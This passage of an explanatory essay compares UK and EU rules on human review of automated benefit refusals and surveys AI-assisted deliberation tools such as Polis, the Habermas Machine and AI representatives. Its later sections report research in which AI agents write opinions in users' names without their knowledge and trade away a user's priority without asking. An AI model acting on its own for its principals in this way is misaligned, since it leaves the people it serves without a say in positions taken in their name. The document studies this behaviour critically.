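- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
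- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks
- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants a person to meet these tests in every decision, and advises organisations to record how. Spot checks aren't enough, because some people's cases would go unchecked. On this view, every prescription after the first 100 in Utah's acne pilot would be solely automated, since no physician approves it beforehand. Designing the system or entering data for it to process doesn't count as involvement either. If nobody judged an office's refusals before they took effect, they would be solely automated even if the office wrote its income rule with former claimants, gathered the evidence by hand and heard appeals generously.

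The draft may also leave a gap for very simple systems. On the ICO's reading, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, makes no decision of its own. The system that classified the worker's holiday pay as wages did evaluate her data, but a cruder program that added up declared income and refused everyone above the limit might fall outside the rules, even though Robodebt showed how much harm a fixed calculation can do.

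The ICO has evidence that organisations misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's finding that many employers were probably making solely automated recruitment decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires.

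The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO has scheduled the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's work on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. The code will probably not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

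Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, wants firmer rules sooner. In September 2026 it concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports the committee's view that reviewers need enough information and independence to reach an objective view that the system's output has not simply shaped. Tom Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the UK government who was writing in a personal capacity, adds that they also need the power and time to act on it. (Crick also cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 oversight policies, which argued that people can't reliably do what such policies ask of them.)

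Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee asked ministers to use their powers under the UK GDPR to put its point about human involvement into law. It also called for an AI Bill, approval of high-risk systems before deployment, and a single independent body to oversee AI. The committee disagreed with the ICO, which had told it that AI's privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee complained that UK law places responsibility mainly on those who use AI systems rather than on those who design them. Laux and Ruschemeier found roughly the reverse imbalance in Article 14.

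Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that the government had until 14 November to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

### One refusal under both laws

The office's decision to refuse the warehouse worker can be lawful in the UK and unlawful in the EU, depending on how the office reached it. The comparison below covers only data protection law and assumes the office used her income data but no health data. Under either system, she can still appeal on the ground that the office got her income wrong.

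| How the office refused the claim | EU | UK since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No official saw it, and no law authorises automated refusals | Prohibited | Allowed with the four safeguards |
| No official saw it, but a law authorises automated refusals | Allowed with the protections in that law | Allowed with the four safeguards |
| An official clicked "approve" without seeing the file | Probably the same as if no official had seen it | The same as if no official had seen it |
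| An official studied the file but missed the holiday pay | Outside Article 22, unless the official drew too strongly on the proposal | Outside the rules on automated decisions |

The difference is clearest when no law authorises automated refusals, but such a law covers many benefits offices. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. The change of February 2026 therefore matters more to public bodies without a similar statute, such as a council department that wants to automate a discretionary grant.

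Where a law authorises automation, the UK claimant may have a clearer right to human intervention than an EU claimant, because Article 22C grants it directly. The GDPR guarantees human intervention for decisions based on a contract or consent, but lets a law that authorises automated decisions set its own protections. The EU claimant is better placed to get an explanation, because the Austrian phone judgment entitles her to learn how the system used her data. Article 22C requires "information about decisions" without specifying whether the UK claimant must be told about the deposit that caused her claim to fail.

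If an official approves the refusal without really reviewing it, the refusal is unlawful in an EU country that has no law authorising automated decisions. In the UK, the office can still refuse her automatically, but it must give her the four safeguards, which it may never have set up because it believed an official was deciding.

UK and EU law could also differ on a conscientious official who has the file, the training and the authority, yet follows nearly every proposal. The ICO's tests focus on what the official does and can do, while the SCHUFA judgment is about how strongly the final decision depends on the score. UK courts may take account of the judgment but don't have to follow it, because the EU court issued it after the UK had left the EU.

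In reality, her claim for an incapacity benefit would also contain medical evidence. If the refusal rests even partly on that evidence, the two systems have much more similar rules. Without her explicit consent, both would generally require a legal basis for the automated decision and a substantial public interest. An office might try to avoid this by checking her income separately, before any software processes the doctor's letter. That would be difficult with a language model that takes in the whole claim at once.

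A proper human review can also leave her with fewer rights. If an official studies the file carefully and still misses the holiday pay, the decision is no longer solely automated, so she loses the special rights to human intervention and to contest the result, and has to rely on the ordinary appeal. The AI Act should fill part of this gap in the EU once its high-risk rules apply. Article 86 will let her ask what role the system played in a decision that harmed her, even if an official made it.

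## The case for people as co-authors of decisions

Suppose the official who reviews the warehouse worker's claim does so properly: she opens the bank statement, reads "holiday pay" and sees that the job has ended. If the office's income rule counts every payment from an employer, whatever it is for, the refusal is still correct under the rule, and she has no ground for overriding it. Whoever wrote the rule had in effect decided the claim months before the worker made it.

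Supporters of co-creation want people involved at that earlier point, while the rule can still change.

### Why approval can come too late

Other people have usually fixed the goal, the options and the framing before a proposed refusal reaches an official. They may have asked a supplier for a system that prevents overpayments rather than one that prevents wrongful refusals. They may have given the official a screen with two buttons, "approve" and "override", and no way to put a question to the claimant. They may also have framed the decision as whether her income is above the limit, though a sensible person might first ask whether one late payment shows that she can support herself. An official can overturn many refusals without changing the goal, the options or the framing.

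Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, object to the human in the loop on similar grounds. They argue that one person has to stand in for everyone with an interest in the system, and often lacks the power to challenge its basic assumptions. That person's job is to keep the system running and prevent disasters, with no room to debate what it is for. They propose "democracy in the loop", in which a group of citizens questions the system and has it changed while it is in use.

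Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compares a human in the loop to a hamster in a wheel, which gets plenty of exercise but doesn't steer. In *Reframing Impact*, Tang (2026) would instead put AI "into the loop of humanity".

The hamster comparison is unfair to an official who has the file and the power to override. If the rule is sound but the system misreads a doctor's letter, a person can help most by checking the case just before the refusal, and no earlier meeting would have caught the mistake. The complaint about timing does hold for faults that the office built into the goal, the options or the framing. Those faults matter a good deal because they affect every claimant in the same position.

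### Three kinds of co-author

Officials, citizens and claimants could all be co-authors, but they would do different work.

Officials can reason and draft with an AI system. In *Lessons from ‘Dragonfly Thinking’*, Roberts and Forsyth describe how policymakers used a set of AI tools from a company that grew out of the Australian National University, where both are professors. Some users expected instant, flawless answers, and others doubted they could trust the tools at all. Roberts and Forsyth advise treating the AI as a co-author whose first draft will need work. The policymaker directs it by explaining the task in detail, then edits by questioning the result. In the benefits office, a policy official might ask for three versions of the income rule, notice that each treats late wages differently, and rewrite one of them.

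Roberts founded the company, so this is a developer's account of her own product. The article leaves open whether a person and an AI achieve more together than either would alone. Co-creation is also some way from normal practice. A paper from IE University reports that public servants still see generative AI mostly as a way to save time.

Citizens can set the rules for the AI systems that affect them. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should have the power to shape these systems, and that access to them is not enough. It describes four tiers of public involvement. In the lowest, people are consumers who fill in feedback forms. In the second, companies take some public input into systems they own. In the third, government agencies set the rules and hold consultations. In the highest, citizens control the goals, the data and the audits. The benefits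 office is in the third tier, where the paper warns that officials may overlook local knowledge. Giving a citizens' panel the final say on the income rule would move the office closer to the highest tier.

Claimants can supply the facts of their own cases and contest the reasons. The economist Glen Weyl and Tang develop this idea in their book on "plurality", their word for technology that helps people who differ to cooperate. The chapter *Adaptive Administration* starts from two opposite complaints about bureaucracy, that it is rigid because forms omit the details of people's lives, and that it is arbitrary because the extra rules and discretion needed for unusual cases make it hard to follow. A language model could ease both problems by letting applicants explain their cases in their own words. The warehouse worker could explain that the money was for a holiday she never took, even if the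 form has no box for it. Weyl and Tang concede that such models are opaque and can inherit bias, and they want collective deliberation to steer them.

Mariani, Sacco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Centered AI for Democracy* that affected people should be able to change the norms inside a system as well as dispute its results. A claimant who changed a norm would become a co-author of the rule.

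### Which arguments support whom

The most practical argument for involving people as co-authors is their local knowledge. A former claimant knows about late holiday pay, and a caseworker who answers the phone knows which letters people misunderstand, but the minister's policy team may know neither. *Definitions digital and distance on AI and policymaking*, an essay from the British anti-poverty charity the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, lists the separation of policy from delivery among the common complaints about policymaking. Tang (2026) compares this to farming, where a single crop can fail all at once, while many small gardens, each tended by people, are less likely to.

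This argument supports a special role for claimants and front-line officials, but not for senior officials or citizens who have never dealt with a benefits office. It also weakens as machines get better at finding the same information, since a language model can now read every old appeal and pick out the ones about holiday pay. But people who accepted a wrongful refusal never filed an appeal, so claimants still know things that the files don't contain.

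People who helped to write a decision can explain it and are more willing to stand behind it. This matters most for officials, who have to sign the decision letter and may have to defend it before a tribunal. An official who compared three drafts can say why she rejected two of them. The argument is weaker for citizens, because 40 people who wrote the income rule may feel that it belongs to them, while the other claimants had no part in it. However, co-authors also tend to defend their own mistakes.

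A third argument is that people learn to judge by doing the work. Stonehaven's *AI in public affairs*, a consultancy's account of its own experiments, asks how junior staff will learn once AI can write the briefings that used to train them. The same problem arises for a new caseworker who has never worked out anyone's income by hand. This argument supports a role for officials, because they will use what they learn in later cases. It also counts against some of the drafting that Roberts and Forsyth recommend, because an official who always starts from an AI draft only practises editing. An office that accepted this argument would have trainees write their own reasons before seeing the AI's.

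Citizens may learn as well. In 2024, Ohren and colleagues held four workshops with about 70 people in total. Each group had to agree on a question before anyone could put it to a chatbot. The organisers call such deliberate obstacles "meaningful frictions". Participants spent time working out what they wanted to know, and then criticised the chatbot's sources and omissions. The workshops did not feed into a real decision, and the evidence consists of field notes and interviews with the facilitators, which do not show how much people learned or whether it lasted.

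The argument from political equality supports co-authorship by citizens but not by officials. Mushkani and colleagues draw on the democratic principle that people should have a say in public decisions that affect them. They add that the public produced much of the data from which AI systems learn. Unlike the argument from local knowledge, this one doesn't depend on better results. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, distinguish between instrumental participation, which is a means to a system that works better, and intrinsic participation, which people are owed. An official who drafts with AI has no more right than anyone else to decide what counts as income, beyond the authority that the law and ministers have given her.

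It is less clear which citizens should decide if the aim is equality. Claimants have the most at stake, but taxpayers fund the benefit and almost anyone might need it one day. If claimants alone made the final decision, they would have more than an equal say. Equality is therefore a reason to choose a random sample of the whole population, or simply to leave the decision to Parliament, whereas local knowledge is a reason to choose claimants. A panel can include both claimants and a random sample, but neither argument determines the proportion.

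### Four phases of a rule on refusals

*AI-enabled co-creation for evidence-based policymaking* (Rizun, Edelmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model of how a public body could share authorship from start to finish, in a repeating cycle of four phases.

| Phase | What people do together | What this could mean for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Co-commissioning | Agree on the problem, the goals and the legal limits | Former claimants and caseworkers help decide whether to automate refusals at all, and which errors are worse |
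| Co-designing | Gather evidence and draft the policy | An AI system sorts 5,000 old appeals, the group notices late holiday pay among them and writes an exception |
| Co-delivering | Carry out the policy and adapt it | Claimants see draft reasons and correct them, and caseworkers report payments that the rule doesn't fit |
| Co-assessing | Compare options, review results and revise | The group reads a sample of refusals every three months and can reopen the rule |

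The model addresses the complaint about timing, because co-commissioning comes before anyone has bought or built a system. Its last phase is a little odd because Rizun and colleagues include the choice between policy options there, and a benefits office would have to make that choice before it refused anybody. An office could fix this by holding one round of assessment before launch and another afterwards.

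The support for the model is thin. Rizun and colleagues built it from earlier research and refined it at an online workshop in January 2025 with nine experts, all listed in the paper as academics. No caseworker or claimant took part, and no public body has tried the model yet. The researchers also found that existing AI tools cluster in co-design, where software sorts and summarises what people have written, and are fewest in co-delivery. That gap is serious for refusals, because co-delivery is where the warehouse worker could correct the entry for her holiday pay. Mariani and colleagues likewise found little research on how public participation changes AI systems.

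### Cost, organised interests and token participation

Participation takes time and money. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that it can also produce worse decisions, and that calls to democratise AI don't justify these drawbacks. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he holds that participation is justified despite them where an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or binds them into a shared scheme. Himmelreich thinks AI creates none of these conditions, and that it coerces people only in areas such as government, where coercion already existed. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that nobody in a digital society can opt out of AI, and that its designers' values spread with it.

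The case for participation at the benefits office hardly depends on that reply, because the office can decide whether the warehouse worker is able to pay her rent, and she has no other office to apply to. But then the reason for participation is the power of the state, whether or not it uses AI, and elections already exist to control that power. Supporters of co-creation need to show that Parliament overlooks something important. In this case they can, because members of Parliament are unlikely to debate how software should treat late holiday pay.

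Open meetings also attract people who are already organised. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that well-funded institutions can dominate the agenda, and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's essay notes that policymakers tend to turn to whoever is easiest to reach. A landlords' association can send someone to six daytime meetings more easily than a person with a bad back and no income can attend them. Paying participants and choosing them at random would help. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on random selection and deliberation, and should study enduring publics instead. A claimants' union that still exists in five years may protect claimants better than a panel that has disbanded, even though the union is the kind of organised group that critics worry about.

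The most damaging objection is that participation is often for show. The office might sign a contract for its system in January. In June it might invite twelve former claimants to comment on the wording of the refusal letters, change "your claim was unsuccessful" to "we could not award your claim", and announce that it has co-created the service. Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on planning, described this pattern in 1969. On her "ladder of citizen participation", informing and consulting people count as tokenism if they have no power over the result.

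Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, use a similar scale, from informing through consulting and involving to co-creating. They find that most civic technology, meaning software for public participation, remains toward the weaker end of this scale. Maas and Moreno Inglés use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that borrow the language of empowerment to make a project look legitimate. Such an exercise can leave claimants worse off than no exercise, because the office can answer complaints about the rule by pointing to the people it consulted.

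Token participation is fairly easy to recognise from the powers participants have. Mushkani and colleagues stress timing, since a group that meets after the main design choices have been made can seldom change them. Maas and Moreno Inglés add the power to refuse a system altogether, which organisers often don't offer. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* reports that public input in other fields has led to the rejection of proposals that communities didn't support. If the twelve former claimants could have stopped the January contract, or forced the office to publish its reasons for overruling them, their participation would have been real even if they had changed very little.

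### When people write the rules and machines apply them

An office can't hold a meeting about each of 1,000,000 claims, because an hour with every claimant would occupy about 600 full-time officials for a year. A panel of 40 people who met for six seven-hour days would use 1,680 hours, which is roughly one official's working year, or six seconds per claim. So the obvious reply to the objection from scale is that people should write the rules and machines should apply them. Tang proposes something close to this, in which society agrees on the roles it wants AI to have and developers train systems "for these roles only".

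WeBuildAI, one of Mushkani and colleagues' examples, shows how people can co-author decisions. Researchers asked donors, volunteers, staff and recipients at an American food charity to choose between pairs of possible deliveries. Software used each person's choices to model their priorities on matters such as distance and need. When a new donation came in, the software ranked the possible recipients under each model and combined the rankings as if they were votes. The participants' priorities could therefore affect every delivery without a meeting each time.

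This arrangement leaves political equality almost intact. Democracies have always made general rules and left others to apply them, and people don't think a law is undemocratic just because Parliament didn't vote on each case.

Rules written by a panel preserve only the local knowledge that its members remember to include. The panel wrote an exception for holiday pay because somebody remembered it. If nobody remembered that employers sometimes refund a deposit for tools, a claimant who receives such a refund is no better off than before. Applying a rule also involves some authorship, because the rule has to be interpreted. Suppose the panel writes "leave out pay for work done before the claim". That could be read to include or exclude pay for a holiday not taken, and a system that does not leave out this pay has made a rule that nobody on the panel supported. The panel could guard against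 this by writing 100 example cases with the answers it intended. The office would run them through the system before launch and after every update, and bring any differences back to the panel.

Even a perfect rule doesn't prevent the system from misreading facts, which was the only problem in the original version of the warehouse worker's case. If all of the system's errors were like that, a rule that everyone had helped write would prevent none of them.

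Claimants therefore need a part in their own cases, and automated messages could make this possible on a large scale. Before each of the 200,000 refusals, the system could send the claimant its draft reasons and a request to explain the deposit that put her over the limit. If one in ten replied and an official spent 20 minutes on each reply, four officials could do the work, compared with about 40 to review every refusal properly. As with appeals, the weakness is that a mistaken refusal would still go ahead if the claimant didn't respond. But more people would probably answer a plain question about a specific payment than file a formal appeal, and the office could check a random sample of the unanswered cases for errors.

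Officials lose the most under the reply, because they no longer learn from ordinary files and have no reasons of their own to defend, unless the office sets aside some claims for them to decide from scratch. The case for officials as co-authors is much stronger in policy work, where they have one income rule to draft and enough time to argue with the AI about it.

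## How citizens and AI systems write decisions together

A panel of 40 people can argue about an income rule in one room. If 4,000 claimants and caseworkers want a say, nobody can read and answer everything they write, so software has to combine their views. Some methods count people's votes on short statements. Others use a language model to draft text that a group might accept. In the newest, an AI agent speaks for someone who isn't there.

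### Polis: votes on short statements

Polis is a website where people discuss an issue, such as refusals at a benefits office, by writing short statements and voting on one another's. They can agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply. Polis stores the votes as a matrix, with 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement.

| | 1. An official should approve every refusal | 2. The system should refuse clear cases alone | 3. Holiday pay from a job that has ended shouldn't count as income | 4. The letter should name the payment that caused the refusal |
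|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | −1 | no vote | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ella | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finn | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Cara left before she reached statement 3. As *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains, Polis replaces a missing vote with the average vote on that statement, which is 0.6 here. It then reduces the four columns to two to draw everyone on a flat map. Principal component analysis, the technique it uses, finds the combinations of statements on which people differ most. Ana, Ben and Cara vote the opposite way from Dev, Ella and Finn on statements 1 and 2, so those two statements largely determine how far left or right each person appears. Statement 3 largely determines how high or low each person appears, which sets Finn apart. Statement 4 has no effect on the map because everyone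 agrees with it.

Next, the software groups people using k-means clustering. It places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Ana, Ben and Cara end up in one group and Dev, Ella and Finn in the other.

To find common ground, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. It adds one to each group's agreements and two to its votes, so that a few unanimous votes don't produce an estimate of 0% or 100%. Statement 4 scores 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64, and statement 3 scores 3/4 × 3/5 = 0.45. Statements 1 and 2 score 0.16 each. The office would learn that people who disagree about automation mostly agree about holiday pay and the refusal letter.

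Multiplying the groups' shares of support protects small groups. Suppose one group has 80 people and the other has 20. A statement that everyone in the large group supports and everyone in the small group opposes scores about 0.04, while a statement that 60% of each group supports scores about 0.35. A simple majority vote would rank the first statement higher, because it has 80% support overall and the second has 60%.

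The grouping is less reliable than the map suggests. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), an analysis of 119 Polis conversations, reports that the software divides participants into two to five groups, with a lower maximum when few people take part. With six people, the maximum is two. Because the minimum is also two, people who agree about almost everything may still look like two camps. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* adds that principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and that some people can end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views, as Finn partly does.

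Polis also records what people think, but little about why. Finn may oppose the holiday pay exception because he thinks it is unfair to people still in work, or because he expects it to delay payments. The office could address the second concern by simplifying the procedure, but it can't tell from his vote which concern he has.

### The Habermas Machine: drafts that a group can criticise

The Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind researchers and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, starts from the reasons people give for their views. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five.

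Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them. The system then uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election, comparing the statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other wins. If none does, another rule, the Schulze method, picks the winner. Under these rules, several near-identical statements can't split the vote and let a less popular one win.

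The system repeats this to produce a few winning drafts, which the participants rank for themselves. Each participant then writes a criticism of the top draft, and the system uses these criticisms to write and select revised drafts. The participants rank the revised drafts and finally choose between the original winner and the top revised draft. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

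To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one person in each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and this test left out the criticism stage. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority. The models are now several generations old, so the 56% is a poor guide to how a current system would do against a skilled mediator.

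The criticism stage seems to matter more. In three further rounds of testing with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether participants simply liked whichever text came last, the researchers ran another test in which some of the later drafts did not use the criticisms. Participants still preferred the drafts that did.

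Group members also moved closer to agreement. In one round, the share of discussions with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the cause may be mediation in general.

The minority view gained influence over the text, although participants' own positions shifted towards the majority overall. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view, which had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% in the revised drafts. A benefits office that published only the final statement would not show how many people had changed their minds, or in which direction.

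The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that employers always pay for unused holiday within a week, the agreed statement could repeat the mistake.

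Participants in these systems never speak to each other, so *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), a framework for judging how democratic such systems are, calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation". That privacy makes it easier to admit to an unpopular view, but it also means a taxpayer who worries about fraud never hears a warehouse worker describe her month without rent money. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

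In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up without new experiments, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider who AI mediation might disadvantage. The second model may predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and the simulated election would then miscount their preferences. The 2024 system also had no mechanism to make the drafts cover a range of views. The researchers suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

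They also propose a way to include 1,000 people. The system would find common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten people, then across groups of ten tables, then across the ten groups. People could check the text at every level, which they couldn't do with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But if 100 of the 1,000 are former claimants and one sits at each table, each is outnumbered nine to one. Their point about holiday pay reaches the second level only if a table's statement includes it, and seating some of them together would help keep it in.

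### A guarantee of proportional representation

A single statement has to leave something out. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and colleagues therefore proposed using a language model to write a short list of statements that proportionally represents the range of opinion.

Suppose 100 people take part and the office wants five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. The model looks for the statement that some group of 20 would rate highest, assigns it to the 20 who like it best, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

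The guarantee covers only groups large enough to deserve their own statement, which here means at least 20 people. If 20 people would all rate the same possible statement at least 4 out of 5, at least one of them must end up with a statement they rate 4 or higher. The guarantee gets stronger as the group grows. If 40 people share that view, at most 19 can end up with a statement they rate below 4, so at least 21 must get one they rate 4 or higher.

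The proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. Real models can't be relied on to do either, so an office would need to ask participants whether the statement assigned to them expresses their view. Somebody also still has to make the decision, because a proportional list might contain two opposite opinions on automatic refusals.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that both Polis and the language-model methods choose statements from a matrix of people and ratings. Most of the ratings in Polis are real votes, whereas the newer systems use a model to infer them.

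### Whether the losing side accepts the result

Whatever the method, some people won't get the result they wanted. Political scientists call their willingness to accept it anyway "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment with 181 Americans to test whether an AI system could increase losers' consent.

Participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had already given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and views. About half, chosen separately, saw a map that placed other participants by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. They had to open three profiles from across the range, with short life stories and clips of the people's own voices. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them, because the researchers had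 arranged for the simulated decision to go against each participant every time.

Among people who hadn't given an interview, the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 76th percentile of those who saw no map. Their understanding of how the group had reached the decision rose by a similar amount. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34 standard deviations, and the evidence for that effect was weaker (p = 0.06). People trusted the process more even though their support for the policies themselves didn't measurably change, and losers' consent requires this kind of trust without agreement.

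The gain in trust was much smaller, at roughly 0.18, for people who had given an interview, although they felt more heard. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, a benefits office that interviews claimants at length and then ignores what they say could do more damage than one that doesn't interview them.

The researchers fixed the experiment's result in advance and chose which profiles appeared on the map to match it, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. The people and voices were real, but the selection misrepresented the balance of opinion. One participant suspected that the percentages were false, then decided that the process was genuine after hearing their own recording. Because the display raised trust in a fixed result, a rise in trust can't show that a consultation was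 fair. The participants also had nothing at stake, and a claimant who loses a benefit may be harder to reassure.

### Sending an AI representative

All these methods take people's time. A warehouse worker with two jobs may not have an hour to spare for Polis, let alone three evenings for an assembly. An AI representative could take part for her.

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website to see what happens when people delegate in this way. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It periodically looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements and sometimes adds one of its own. It can do all this without the user knowing that the discussion exists. A weekly email tells the user about one of the agent's recent actions, and the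 user can edit or withdraw anything the agent has written.

The agents' opinions were too alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 means that two texts are practically the same. When an agent first interviewed its user about the topic, the average fell to 0.649, though only 33 opinions were written this way. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes on a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that the language model filled gaps in its notes with its usual answer.

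Users rarely corrected their agents. Only 8 of 91 people whose agents the website hosted had ever revised an opinion. When a user did correct the notes, the agent's contributions to earlier discussions did not change.

Low and colleagues also found a conflict between agreement and usefulness. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had two AI models judge the results. The website's own method ranked first for representing the agents' views, but the judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A ministry can't do much with a statement like "treat late payments fairly" without knowing which payments it covers, for how long and who checks.

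*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Each of 746 Americans helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. In the first, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. In the second, they joined the discussion themselves, with four AI agents playing invented people. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

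Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with agents at 6.9 and with the single system at 6.1. They rated direct discussion and agents about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% when based on participants' comparison of all three at the end. Neither figure compares agents with a meeting of real people, because nobody in the study attended one. When asked to imagine such a meeting, participants split evenly over whether they would prefer it to sending an agent.

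An earlier stage of the research ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people. Agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for exact figures or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. If landlords could afford a better model than claimants, or knew to tell their agents to be stubborn, one agent per person would not give everyone an equal say. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they haven't tested that.

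### When participation has itself been automated

The methods leave people with steadily less to do.

| Method | What the person does | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Polis | Writes statements and votes on them | Missing votes, the groups and the scores |
| Habermas Machine | Writes an opinion, ranks drafts and criticises the winner | The drafts, and predicted rankings to choose among them |
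| Pluralistic agents | Answers an interview on the topic | Every argument and concession in the discussion |
| Habermolt, when the agent acts alone | Answers questions about their views in general | The choice of topic, the opinion and the ranking |

A reasonable test of participation is whether the person considered the question before a contribution in their name counted. By that test, the Habermas Machine automates only the drafting, while a Habermolt agent acting alone also automates participation. The agent's user becomes a human on the loop, who can step in later but usually doesn't. Merely supplying data doesn't count as involvement under this test, nor does it under the UK regulator's draft guidance.

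Pluralistic agents are only partly co-creation, because the person has thought about the topic but the agent does the bargaining. Suppose the warehouse worker tells her agent that she wants holiday pay left out of the income rule and clearer refusal letters. The agent gives up the first to secure the second without anyone asking her, though she cared about both. One participant in the study by Anthis and colleagues complained of feeling that their agent had been "steamrolled". The office could largely fix this by sending her the proposed deal and counting her support only if she approves it.

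Defenders of delegation to AI agents can point out that voters already let members of Parliament bargain for them. But members vote in public and have to seek re-election. An agent's mistakes are scattered across discussions that its user may never open, and each discussion it joins adds to what the user must check. Delegation is easier to defend as a way to give a say to people who would otherwise have none than as a replacement for asking citizens directly.

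### Whether governments have acted on the results

Taiwan's use of Polis in 2015 is the best-known government case. Ministries were working out how to regulate Uber. vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers ran with the government, invited the public, including drivers and passengers, to vote on statements. Supporters and opponents of Uber formed separate groups, but both backed conditions such as proper insurance for passengers. Officials took the points of agreement into a broadcast meeting with Uber and the taxi industry. In 2016, the government adopted rules for app-based taxis that reflected several of these points.

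The consultation therefore fed into a real decision. Its effect on that decision is harder to establish, because taxi drivers were protesting and the government would have had to write some rule anyway. The consultation didn't end the dispute. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines, then returned that spring by working with licensed car rental companies.

There is less evidence from newer systems. Anthis and colleagues mention that Washington, D.C.'s technology office used the platform Deliberation.io in 2025 to support public discussion, but they don't connect it to any policy change. The experiments with the Habermas Machine, the map of voices and the AI representatives didn't inform government decisions.

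Better software may not remove the main obstacle, which is getting officials to respond to what citizens write. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined ordinary consultations on AI policy in Australia (510 comments), the United States (326) and Colombia (73). Officials could have read all of these comments without AI, but Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that they had responded to them.

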